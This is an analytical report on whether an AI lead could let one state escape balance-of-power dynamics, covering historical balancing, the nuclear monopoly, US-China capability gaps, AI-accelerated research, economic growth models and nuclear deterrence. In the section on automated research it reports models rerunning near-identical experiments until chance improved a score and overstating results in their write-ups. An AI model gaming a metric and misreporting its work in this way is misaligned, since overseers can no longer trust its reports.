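# Balance of power theory and whether AI enables unipolar dominance

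## What does balance-of-power theory predict when one state pulls ahead?

Balance-of-power theory predicts that when one state grows strong enough to dominate the rest, the others will arm or ally against it until it no longer can. Some writers on advanced AI think a state with a large enough lead in the technology could pull too far ahead for the others to stop it. It would then have what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow complete world domination.

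How far that argument can rely on balance-of-power theory depends on how well the theory has predicted what happens when one state pulls ahead. Its record on past cases is more mixed than its reputation suggests.

### Meanings of the phrase

Hans Morgenthau, whose 1948 textbook *Politics Among Nations* shaped the study of international relations for a generation, used "balance of power" to mean four things: a policy aimed at a certain state of affairs, an actual state of affairs, a roughly equal distribution of power, and any distribution of power at all. Under the last meaning, even a very unequal distribution counts as a balance of power. The political scientist Ernst Haas criticized this looseness in 1953, when the idea was back in fashion after the League of Nations' methods, collective security and arbitration, had failed to keep the peace. He counted eight meanings in use, some of which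 contradicted each other. Writers had used the phrase for both equilibrium and hegemony, and for both peace and war.

In this report, a balance of power is a distribution of power in which no single state can dominate the others. Balance-of-power theory is the claim that states tend to produce such a distribution and to restore it after a disruption. Scholars describe how concentrated power is by the number of great powers, which they call the system's polarity. A system with one great power is unipolar, one with two is bipolar, and one with three or more is multipolar.

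### Waltz's argument and Walt's amendment

Kenneth Waltz gave the theory its most influential modern form in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). The argument runs roughly like this:

- No authority stands above states. Waltz calls this condition anarchy, which does not mean disorder. It means that a state under attack has no police to call.
- States want at least to survive. Some want a great deal more, up to ruling everyone else, but the argument needs only the minimum.
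- Each state must therefore look after its own safety. It can build up its own strength (internal balancing) or join with other states (external balancing).
- If two coalitions form, secondary states that are free to choose will join the weaker one, because the stronger one is the danger to them.
- Balances of power therefore keep forming, whether or not any government is trying to create one.

Waltz considers the last step the most important. He compares it to a market, where firms seeking profit arrive at a price that none of them chose. The prediction therefore doesn't depend on leaders' intentions. Even a well-meaning dominant state should provoke resistance, because other states can't be sure its intentions will stay good.

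Bandwagoning, the opposite of balancing, means siding with the stronger state. Waltz illustrates it with the race for a party's nomination. Candidates join forces against the front-runner until someone is clearly going to win, and then the losers rush to join the winner. They can do this because they will survive losing a nomination. But a state that helps a stronger one to final victory may lose its independence, so Waltz expects states to keep resisting.

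This logic has a gap in the case AI would test, a single dominant state, because Waltz assumes a contest between at least two sides. *Balance of Power Theory in Today's International System* (Sun 2014), a student essay that works through Waltz's text, notes that critics have therefore doubted whether the theory covers a unipolar world. Sun thinks it does, because anarchy persists under one great power as it does under several. On Sun's account, whether states balance depends on how they read the leader's intentions, how much they care about relative position, and what they happen to learn in a crisis. Because this account includes intentions and chance, it predicts only that a balance may form.

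Stephen Walt had already brought intentions back into the theory with *The Origins of Alliances* (1987). He argued that states balance against threats, and that the threat a state poses depends on its total power, proximity, offensive capability and how aggressive it looks. This explains why Western Europe allied with the United States in the Cold War even though the Soviet Union was weaker, since the Soviet army was much closer. Walt examined 36 alliances in the Middle East between 1955 and 1979 and found balancing far more common than bandwagoning, or allying with the threatening state. American statesmen had long assumed the reverse and had justified a good deal of Cold War policy on that basis.

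Randall Schweller objected that Walt had looked only at states under threat, where one would expect to find resistance. In *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994), Schweller argued that states also join the stronger side to gain territory, spoils or a place in the new order. Italy declared war on a collapsing France in June 1940 for reasons of this kind. If the leader in AI can offer its friends cheap medicine, growth and protection, other states will likewise have motives besides fear.

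### The historical record

Most of the evidence for balancing comes from modern Europe, where coalitions stopped Louis XIV, Napoleon and, twice, Germany. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) looks beyond modern Europe. In a companion article, William Wohlforth and eight co-authors draw on eight case studies covering more than 2,000 years. The cases include the ancient Near East, Greece and Persia, Rome, ancient India, the Warring States of China, the Americas before and after the European conquest, and East Asia up to 1900. They found no general tendency toward balance. Hegemony was common and sometimes lasted for centuries.

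States in these systems did try to balance. A coalition of smaller kingdoms fought Assyria at Qarqar in 853 BCE and seems to have checked its advance for some years, but Assyria later dominated the region. In China, six kingdoms formed alliances against Qin, but the alliances broke, often because Qin bribed or threatened a member. By 221 BCE Qin had conquered all six. Balancing repeatedly failed because each state hoped another would do the resisting. Many also struggled to copy the reforms that had made the leader strong.

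The group argues that two factors best explained whether a hegemon emerged: how well a conqueror could administer what it took, and whether new powers entered the system from outside. Waltz's theory includes neither. The second factor can't prevent hegemony today, because the system is global and no new powers can enter from outside it.

Eight cases is a small sample, and there is little ancient evidence about who feared whom. The study still seriously weakens the claim that balancing is close to a law, because balancing failed in so many places.

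Europe may be a special case. Levy and Thompson (2010) found in *Balancing on Land and at Sea* that, over the last five centuries, great powers frequently allied against the strongest power on the European continent but much less often against the strongest sea power in the world. In an earlier paper (2005), they found that coalitions against the leading European power tended to form once it held about a third of the great powers' military capabilities, but did not form reliably against weaker leaders. At sea, by contrast, balancing coalitions became fewer and smaller as naval power became more concentrated, and alliances with the leading sea power became more frequent and larger.

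Levy and Thompson attribute the difference to what each leading state wants. Sea powers care more about access to markets than about taking territory from other great powers, so those states have less to fear from them. Sea powers also tend to keep small armies, and navies cannot occupy inland territory. Their argument would explain why no coalition formed against the United States after 1991.

If a state leading in AI mostly sells access to its systems and leaves other governments alone, it resembles a trading sea power, and others may accept its lead for a long time. If its systems could disarm a rival or control a rival's networks, it is more like a continental army on the border, and other states may balance against it.

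States can also balance by building up their own military power, without forming alliances. Parent and Rosato (2015), in *Balancing in Neorealism*, found that over the past two centuries great powers have typically avoided balancing by alliance but have consistently armed themselves and imitated their rivals' military advances. This prediction of the theory has held up best and is the most relevant to a technology race. It suggests that resistance to an AI leader would appear more in rivals' spending and research than in treaties.

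In *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, Nexon reviewed four books on balance-of-power theory and advised realists to adopt a broader account of how states compete for power. In a post for the blog Duck of Minerva, Nexon wrote that the stronger variants of the theory cannot survive the arguments and evidence in those books. A weak variant might survive, but only if it stops tying what states do to how power ends up distributed across the whole system. Under that variant, states often try to balance, but a balance of power need not result.

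### Unipolarity after the Cold War

The collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 tested the theory by leaving one state far ahead of all the others. Waltz expected new great powers to rise in response, with Japan, Germany and China as the likely candidates. In 1993 Christopher Layne, another realist, predicted that unipolarity would give way to multipolarity between 2000 and 2010.

By 2006 that had not happened. Layne (2006), in *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited*, acknowledged that the two of them had predicted a quick return to multipolarity, but held that American dominance would still end. By then, scholars were arguing largely over what counts as balancing. No hostile alliance had formed and no rival had matched American military power, but some scholars argued that states were resisting by quieter means, such as diplomatic obstruction and efforts to depend less on Washington. Layne sided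 with those who found the traditional definition too narrow. Widening it risks counting almost any disagreement with the leading state as confirmation of the theory.

Wohlforth had offered a different explanation in 1999, in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*. Balancing costs money and risks retaliation, and both the expense and the risk grow as the leader pulls further ahead. Past a certain threshold, no single state could plausibly close the gap, and a coalition large enough to do it would be very hard to assemble because each potential member would prefer that another went first. Geography made balancing even harder for the challengers of the 1990s. If China, Russia, Japan or Germany had armed heavily, it would have alarmed its neighbours long before it worried the United States across an ocean.

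Stephen Brooks and Wohlforth extended the case in their 2008 book, *World Out of Balance*. They recall that they had set out to write a paper showing how the major theories imply strong external limits on American power, but could not make it work. Either the theories did not have those implications or there was little evidence for them.

If the threshold argument and the European findings are both right, states tolerate a modest lead, resist a dangerous one, and stop resisting once the lead is overwhelming. A state that moved quickly from a modest lead to an overwhelming one might therefore never face a serious coalition. No one has measured how large a lead must be before balancing stops. The United States of the 1990s is the only modern case of a state that may have passed that point, but it was also a distant, rich democracy with many willing allies, so its example cannot show whether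 states stop balancing because a lead is overwhelming or because the leader seems tolerable.

China is now the main evidence on both sides. In a 2023 essay, *The Myth of Multipolarity*, Brooks and Wohlforth conceded that the American lead had shrunk and described the world as partially unipolar. They argued that China is the clear number two but cannot yet project military power globally, and that turning economic weight into advanced military technology takes far longer than it once did. Jennifer Lind disagreed in *Back to Bipolarity* (2024). She compared China with past great powers, many of which were much weaker than the leading state of their day, and concluded that the world is already bipolar.

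Part of this disagreement is over how large a lead makes the system unipolar. According to Sun's essay, American output was about twice the Soviet Union's at the height of the Cold War ($5,200 billion against $2,700 billion) and about twice China's around 2012 ($16,000 billion against $8,200 billion). Yet most scholars called the Cold War system bipolar and the 2012 system unipolar.

The policy debate divides the same way. According to the think tank Defense Priorities, supporters of American primacy regard global hegemony as stable, while advocates of restraint expect it to overextend the United States and provoke other powers into balancing.

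Whichever side is right about China, the predicted timing was wrong. Waltz later wrote that the theory can predict that a new balance will form, but not how long it will take. This makes the theory very hard to refute and limits its use for AI. China needed about three decades of fast growth to become a contender, and a balance that takes that long to return is little help against an AI lead that could become decisive in two or three years.

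### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945–1949

The closest precedent for a short lead in a decisive technology is the atomic bomb. The United States tested its first in July 1945, used the weapon to destroy two cities, and was the only state that had it for four years, until the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949.

The United States had very few atomic bombs at first. The stockpile was 2 weapons in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949, according to the US government's declassified count. The early bombs weighed around five tons each, and a team of about forty needed two days to assemble one. In 1948 the air force had only about thirty bombers fitted to carry them. In May 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon assessed a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. The committee estimated that 2.7 million people would die and the Soviet Union would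 lose 30 to 40 percent of its industrial capacity. It concluded that the attack would not by itself bring surrender or stop the Red Army from overrunning Western Europe.

American leaders first tried to trade their nuclear monopoly for international control. Zaidi and Dafoe argue, in a work reviewed in Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), that between 1944 and 1951 governments took seriously proposals that would normally have looked naive. The main one was the Baruch Plan, which Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations in June 1946. Under the plan, an international authority would control uranium and run all dangerous nuclear activities. It could punish violators without being subject to a Security Council veto, and the United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working.

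The Soviet Union wanted the ban before the controls. Under Baruch's sequence, it would have had to open its territory and stop its own programme while the Americans kept both their weapons and their knowledge of how to make more. Boudreaux and colleagues, in Hatz's summary, conclude that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute the failure more broadly to Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues also point out that the nuclear powers agreed on a non-proliferation treaty only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. If they are right, rivals may be least willing to trust a leading state's offer when that state has the most to offer.

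The American nuclear monopoly did not make the Soviet Union cautious about Europe either. It did not deter Stalin from cutting the land routes to West Berlin in June 1948. President Truman sent B-29s to Britain as a signal, though they were not fitted for atomic bombs, and supplied the city by air for almost a year. Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949. American nuclear power may have discouraged him from shooting down the transport planes, but this is hard to prove either way.

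Meanwhile the Soviet Union did what the theory predicts. Within two weeks of Hiroshima, Stalin put the secret police chief, Lavrentiy Beria, in charge of a crash programme to build an atomic bomb. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, physicists at Los Alamos, had already given the Soviets details of the plutonium bomb, and the device they tested in August 1949 was a close copy. As late as July 1949, the CIA thought mid-1953 was the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb. Toby Ord, another of the writers in Hatz's review, concludes that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, the key ideas in AI would leak and rival teams would be close behind.

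Some Americans wanted to use the nuclear monopoly before it ended. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, suggested after the war that a ruthlessly realistic country would destroy any unfriendly state's capacity to build the bomb. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured attacking soon. The government discussed preventive war but rejected it, most explicitly in NSC-68, the strategy paper of April 1950. NSC-68 argued that the idea was morally repugnant to Americans, that a first blow would probably not force the Soviet Union to give in, and that Soviet forces would seize much of Eurasia in reply. The United States had too few bombs to be confident of winning while its monopoly lasted, and the Soviet Union had the bomb by the time the United States had hundreds.

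This suggests that the length of a lead matters less than what the leader can build and use during it. The American nuclear lead was frightening but didn't last long enough to be decisive, largely because bombs depended on slow, enormous factories for plutonium and enriched uranium.

AI may not share that bottleneck. A developer can copy a trained model onto as many chips as it controls, so going from a first success to large-scale use could take days. Easy copying also helps a thief, who can run a stolen model as it is, whereas the Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build reactors after it obtained Fuchs's designs. AI is also a general-purpose technology, an objection that many of the critics in Hatz's review raise to comparing it with the bomb. The bomb did nothing for American productivity, but an AI lead could raise output and speed up research even if its owner never threatened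 anyone, and the lead might widen while rivals tried to close it.

Nuclear tests and AI training also differ in how they can be detected. An American weather aircraft picked up fallout from the first Soviet nuclear test within days, and Truman announced the test in September 1949. Training a powerful AI model leaves no such trace in the atmosphere, so a state could fall dangerously far behind without knowing it had anything new to balance against. The leading state could also believe it still had a monopoly after that monopoly had ended.

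## Could an AI lead put one state beyond its rivals' reach?

Bostrom introduced the term decisive strategic advantage in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state has this advantage if it could achieve complete world domination, whether or not it chooses to. That requires a much larger lead than the one at which Wohlforth expects other states to stop balancing. By Wohlforth's account, the United States had passed his lower threshold in the 1990s, yet it could not have conquered Russia.

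Bostrom's argument depends on the length of the "takeoff", the time AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In past technology races, the leader was usually ahead by a few months to a few years. If the takeoff lasts decades, a project six months ahead has a rival close behind it throughout. But if it lasts only a week, that project finishes before the runner-up starts and is then the only one with superintelligence for most of six months.

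In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) use the term "dominance doctrine" for the belief that an AI lead will put one state beyond its rivals' reach. Its proponents expect this to happen through intelligence recursion, in which AI systems build their successors without human involvement. Once human researchers no longer limit the pace, they argue, the better system improves faster, so any gap can only widen. The leader then uses the same research ability to develop weapons until it can easily disarm its opponents.

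Bostrom's definition doesn't specify how long the advantage must last, but later writers usually add that the leader must be able to keep it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Amadori and colleagues quote, lists as a separate assumption that the leader can, past some point, hold or extend its lead indefinitely. The American nuclear monopoly would not have met this condition, because it ended after four years.

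The doctrine therefore works only if the lead grows and the leader can turn better AI into either overwhelming wealth or a way to fight nuclear-armed rivals without suffering retaliation.

### The gap between American and Chinese models

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index of AI capability. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

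Press reports from 2026 mostly give the US-China AI gap as a percentage, but their figures vary widely. In April, Caixin Global (2026) reported a gap of 2.7%, from Stanford's AI Index. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) gave Bloomberg Intelligence's estimates of 9% in May and 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. By October, the state-run paper's article *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, citing export controls, immature domestic chips and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on another model's outputs).

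Stanford's 2.7% and Bloomberg Intelligence's 9% almost certainly measure different things. A percentage gap can also understate a lead when a test is nearly solved, because two models separated by months of research can score within 3% of each other. Bostrom's argument is about time, so the estimates in months are more useful. They show a lead that has risen and fallen without clearly growing. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones. Many strong open-weight models are Chinese, so this is weak evidence that China has kept pace.

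These comparisons mostly cover models the public can use. If American companies hold back stronger systems than Chinese companies do, the real gap is larger.

A single estimate of China's lag also doesn't show where its capability comes from. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what China produces with its own chips, talent and data from what it gets from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and returning staff. If the American share is large, Washington could widen the gap by closing these channels. A large share would also mean that China can follow closely but would struggle to overtake the United States.

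### AI-accelerated research

The best evidence that a lead could start to grow comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks at the American AI company Anthropic, reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

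*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports a central estimate of 1.9 times for the speed-up, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could accelerate other developers.

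Doubling overall progress implies a much larger boost to researchers, as Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

- A model's capability depends on the computing power that goes into training it and on the quality of the algorithms. If only the algorithms improve faster, they must improve roughly two to three times as fast to double progress overall.
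- Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and computing power grows no faster than before, the speed-up is the square root of the increase in labour. Labour must therefore rise four- to ninefold.
- Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so the boost today must be larger still. Cotra guesses about tenfold. Anthropic staff informally report twelvefold.

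If the acceleration compounds, Cotra's naive extrapolation is superintelligence within a year. But the square root in the calculation also makes a runaway less likely, because ten times the labour yields only about twice the progress as long as experiments still need chips. Chips are therefore a large part of any lasting lead, and American companies have more of them.

Epoch AI's test of whether AI can do research alone gave a much less impressive result (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch gave two models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours of computing time each on specialised chips. It asked them to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for slower training, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.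 Both reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups overstated the results. Newer models that had probably seen the published paper in training still failed to match the human method.

The two findings are compatible because METR measured a company where people choose the research questions and check the answers, while Epoch AI measured models working on their own. Similarly, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* notes that earlier evaluations mostly cover narrow tasks where success is easy to verify. AI now seems to speed up human researchers a great deal, but intelligence recursion, which the dominance doctrine needs, has not started. It may not be far off. Owen and Bye think recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have. In early November 2026, Cotra reports, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that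 it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration by AI. In an amended filing on 10 November, the company said it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models rather than what it has observed from current ones.

Even a large acceleration widens the gap between countries only if the follower doesn't get it too. Suppose China is seven months behind. If the pace of American progress doubles while China's doesn't change, after a year the gap is nineteen months of progress at the old pace. If both double, the gap in capability stays the same, and China reaches the current American level in three and a half months instead of seven. METR looked only at Anthropic, so its assessment doesn't show which case is closer to the truth.

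### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A leader might also become dominant by getting rich. Forethought researcher Tom Davidson tests this idea in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). In recent history, economies have grown roughly exponentially. If two economies grow at the same rate, one that starts eight times as large as the other stays eight times as large.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any task a person can, might change this. When output can buy more AI workers and robots, which produce more output, growth itself speeds up. Davidson represents this with the equation

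Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is time and k sets how strongly size feeds back into growth. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so a bigger economy grows faster.

In this example, k = 0.001 and t is in years. World output is 75, of which the leader has 30, a follower has 20 and everyone else has 25. The leader initially grows at 3% a year and the follower at 2%. The last column of the table shows what happens if the follower and everyone else form a trading bloc and grow as one economy.

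| Year | Leader | Follower alone | Leader's size relative to follower | Bloc of follower and others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 20 | 1.5 | 45 |
| 10 | 43 | 25 | 1.7 | 82 |
| 20 | 75 | 33 | 2.25 | 450 |
| 30 | 300 | 50 | 6 | beyond the model's range |

Against the follower alone, the leader's advantage grows from 1.5:1 to 6:1 in thirty years. Against the bloc, the leader is only a sixth of its rival's size after twenty years. The equation eventually gives infinite output (after about 22 years for the bloc), so it can only illustrate growth before physical limits set in.

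The bloc is an economic balancing coalition and, like past balancing coalitions, is vulnerable to the leader buying off a member. If the follower takes a good offer and trades with the leader instead, the leader's side has 50 and everyone else has 25.

Davidson concludes that a country needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. The United States has about a quarter, and a rise like Britain's during the industrial revolution would take it to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half, so a bloc of allies is more likely to succeed than a single country. But once 51% of the world has outgrown the other 49%, a majority within the bloc could outgrow the remaining members in the same way, and members who foresee this might refuse to start. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold the bloc together, and that a single government could stop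 its own country from splitting.

No country makes everything it needs. The United States would have to replace foreign suppliers such as ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-making machines. Davidson doesn't think this dependence is decisive, because a country whose output doubles every year could accept a short slump in exchange for lasting dominance.

Davidson takes diffusion to other states much more seriously. Copying is easier than inventing, which helped Japan and later China grow faster than the United States for decades. Rivals can train their models on the outputs of any AI that the leader sells, and they can buy its robots and take them apart. The leader's own companies would also spread the technology, because the people, factories and raw materials that AI needs are mostly abroad. An American AI might teach workers in German factories to build advanced robots,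 which would then be in Germany. To stop such sales, Washington would have to make the United States poorer in the short run.

Automated research might leak less than human research. AIs can't quit for a competitor or talk at conferences, and a company can run millions of copies in a closed data centre. A company could also tell its AIs not to help foreign firms copy it. But anyone who steals the model gets the whole research workforce at once, and someone still has to sell physical products for the leader to profit. I expect secrecy to slow the spread of automated research more than the spread of machines that people can buy.

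The advantage from a lead also depends on how fast the economy grows. Davidson estimates that right after AGI the stock of machines and factories would take about a year to double, though according to a later note to the piece, faster growth is more plausible once AI has greatly improved itself. With a one-year doubling time, a seven-month head start makes an economy about 1.5 times as large as it would otherwise be, which is a big advantage but not world domination. Davidson suggests that a country could make a temporary economic lead permanent by seizing resources in space while it was ahead, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth.

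### Adoption by armies and economies

Davidson's model treats technology as something a country has or lacks, but historians of technology and war have found that using a technology well is harder than acquiring it.

Michael Horowitz, in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), argues that how fast a military innovation spreads depends on how much it costs and how much an armed force must reorganise to use it. Money alone can't bring about that reorganisation, and successful militaries often resist it most. Britain built the first aircraft carriers, but its navy long treated them as support for battleships, while the United States and Japan made carriers the centre of their fleets. A state with a lead in AI and a proud, well-funded military could likewise fail to reorganise around the technology.

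Jeffrey Ding makes a similar argument about whole economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that great powers have risen mainly by spreading general-purpose technologies through many industries, and less by inventing them first. Germany led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States spread machine tools and standardised manufacturing more widely and became the leading economy. Japan was strong in electronics a century later but did not overtake the United States. The key asset was a broad supply of ordinary engineers who could adapt new technology to local needs.

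If Ding is right, the country with the best model may not gain the most from it. China could be seven months behind in research and still ahead in putting AI into its factories. However, AI may itself do the engineering work that adoption requires. If a model can redesign a production line and train the workers, countries will adopt AI faster than they adopted electricity, and a lead in invention will matter sooner. Other states would also adopt it faster, if the leader allows sales to them.

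### Nuclear retaliation

Even a state that clears all these hurdles and becomes far richer and better armed than any other might be unable to dominate a poor country that has nuclear weapons. The political scientist James Fearon makes this argument in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*.

Fearon's example is North Korea, whose population is 7% the size of the United States' and whose economy is tiny. Before nuclear weapons, such a country would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. Today the United States has thousands more warheads than North Korea but can't safely invade it, and hasn't managed to make it give up its weapons programme. The example doesn't isolate the effect of nuclear weapons, because North Korea survived for half a century before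 its first nuclear test, with China's help, and Fearon notes that Seoul is also dangerously exposed to ordinary missiles.

Economic size, the subject of Davidson's model, counts for much less between states with second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Fearon compares conventional war to wrestling, where the stronger side wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, where each side bids by accepting more risk of catastrophe. A weaker state that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger one.

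Dominance below the nuclear level is still possible. Fearon accepts that AI could help a state defeat a non-nuclear opponent or take marginal territory from a nuclear one. China might use AI-guided targeting to disable American forces in the Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. But to gain a decisive strategic advantage over a nuclear rival, the leader would need to escape retaliation, through a successful counterforce attack (one aimed at the rival's nuclear forces) or a defence that stopped whatever survived.

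Nuclear states protect their weapons largely by hiding them in submarines and on mobile launchers. AI could search for these weapons continuously and find them by combining faint signals from satellites and undersea sensors. If an attacker then destroyed most of them in a first strike, its missile defences would have to stop only the few that survived. According to Amadori and colleagues, some believers in the dominance doctrine expect automated factories to build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile, or expect cyberattacks to disable retaliation altogether.

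Destroying a rival's entire nuclear force in a first strike is hard even when each attack is very reliable. Suppose the rival has 200 nuclear targets, and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 200 is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, and on average two survive. Raising the chance per target to 99.9% raises the chance of complete success to only about 82%. Small arsenals are much more exposed, since an attacker facing 20 targets needs only a 99% chance against each to reach the same 82%.

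The targets might not be independent, however. If an attacker disabled the rival's command system, hundreds of surviving missiles might never receive an order to launch. The attacker would then need one success instead of 200. Fearon replies that the disruption would be temporary, so the attacker would also have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before communications came back. States can also keep command systems off outside networks and prepare for losing them. British prime ministers, for instance, write sealed letters telling submarine commanders what to do if the government no longer exists. A shared cause of failure could also hurt the attacker, since one error in its targeting software could make hundreds of weapons miss.

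Fearon's most important objection is that nobody can test such an attack. Thousands of pieces of hardware and software would have to work together for the first time while an opponent tried to deceive them. An AI could run simulations, but it couldn't check their assumptions against a real case. If the leader believes it has a 99.9% chance of destroying each target and the true chance is 95%, its chance of destroying all 200 is about one in 28,500.

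The defender also has many cheap ways to make the problem harder. It can build decoys, or keep submarines in inland lakes such as Baikal. If missile defences improve, it can deliver weapons by other means. Fearon points to Russia's nuclear-powered Poseidon torpedo, which Russia developed partly out of concern about American missile defence. He also suggests that a desperate state could smuggle small bombs into the leading state's cities in advance.

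Edward Geist goes further in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). According to Fearon, Geist argues that combining sensor data well enough to find every weapon may be computationally intractable, so that no computer could do it however intelligent its software. I find this less convincing than the point about testing. Intractability results usually concern the hardest versions of a problem, and finding a navy's handful of submarines may be an easier one. Decoys matter partly because they let the defender make the problem harder.

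Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani took a broadly similar view in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025, doubting that AI will soon let a state escape nuclear retaliation but warning that fear of such a breakthrough could drive states to build more weapons and take more risks with them.

Fearon's case is strong if the change is slow, but weaker if it is fast. A state can disconnect its command systems or deploy decoys fairly quickly, but it usually needs more than a decade to design and build a new class of submarines. A rival with a small arsenal and little warning might not adapt in time. The leader would also need time to build hardware such as ocean sensors and missile interceptors, even with better AI. If factories take around a year to double even after AGI, a seven-month lead is probably too short for a disarming attack on Russia, unless the leader can do it with software alone.

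## Would rivals try to stop the leader, and could threats of sabotage keep the peace?

If a state needs years to turn an AI lead into weapons and wealth, its rivals have that long to respond. So far, rivals have mostly responded by spending money, and there is no public record of one state attacking another's AI research.

### Balancing over AI so far

China's response looks like internal balancing. In 2017 its government adopted a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. After the United States barred sales of the most advanced AI chips and chip-making tools to China in October 2022, the Chinese government spent heavily on making its own, including a 344-billion-yuan (about $47 billion) chip fund in 2024. But the plan came five years before the export controls, and a government that wanted only growth and prestige would also have paid for chips and models.

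The United States uses export controls to prolong its lead. In 2023 it persuaded Japan and the Netherlands, which make much of the world's chip-making equipment, to restrict their exports too. But its policy has been inconsistent. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China in exchange for a quarter of the revenue, which a government would be unlikely to do if it believed the race would decide who dominates the world.

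No coalition has formed against the American lead, and some states have moved closer to it for the kind of reasons Schweller described. In 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the Emirati company G42, which had agreed to remove Chinese equipment. A year later the United Arab Emirates and Washington agreed on a huge data-centre campus running on American chips. European governments buy American AI while paying for some of their own computing centres. This fits Parent and Rosato's finding that great powers arm and imitate more reliably than they ally.

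In March 2026, Iran struck Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States, but apparently not to slow AI development. The sites were commercial cloud facilities, and there is no public evidence of such a motive.

In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asked why nobody had yet seen threats or sabotage against AI progress beyond export controls. Michael Mazarr gives a plausible answer in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, while Chinese experts mostly see a gradual contest in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. Sabotage may also have happened in secret.

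### Danger near parity and danger before a leap

Balance-of-power theorists usually worry about one state becoming much stronger than the rest. In *World Politics* (1958), A. F. K. Organski set out power transition theory, arguing instead that a dominant state keeps the peace because nobody can challenge it, and that war becomes likely when a dissatisfied challenger catches up. In *The War Ledger* (1980), Organski and Jacek Kugler found that since 1870 the strongest powers had fought major wars with each other only when one was overtaking another, and that only half of such cases led to war.

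Graham Allison popularised a similar idea, the Thucydides trap, in *Destined for War* (2017). He named it after the Greek historian who claimed that Sparta went to war because it feared the growth of Athens. Allison counted 16 cases over 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and found that 12 ended in war.

Critics object mainly to the choice of cases. Japan's economy in 1941 was a small fraction of America's, so Japan was not about to overtake the United States. Rivalry between Britain and Germany does not explain the First World War well, because the war began with a quarrel between Austria-Hungary and Serbia that drew in Russia. There are only 16 cases, so reclassifying a few would greatly change the share that ended in war. Both of Allison's cases from after 1945 ended without war, perhaps because of nuclear weapons.

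A weaker state that expects AI to put the leader far ahead also has a reason to act soon, unlike a state that is catching up, which has a good reason to wait because its position improves every year. In 1941 Japan's leaders thought they had to act soon because the United States was rearming and had cut off their oil. In 1914 German generals feared the army that Russia would have by 1917.

Power transition theory would predict calm once the leader was far ahead. The most dangerous period would come earlier, when a trailing rival could see that the leader was about to pull far ahead and still had some way to prevent it.

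### The logic of preventive attack

A preventive attack is one a state makes now because it expects its rival to be stronger later. War destroys things that both sides want, so they should usually prefer a deal. The political scientist Robert Powell showed that a deal can fail when power is about to shift, because the side growing stronger cannot commit to keeping today's terms once it no longer has to.

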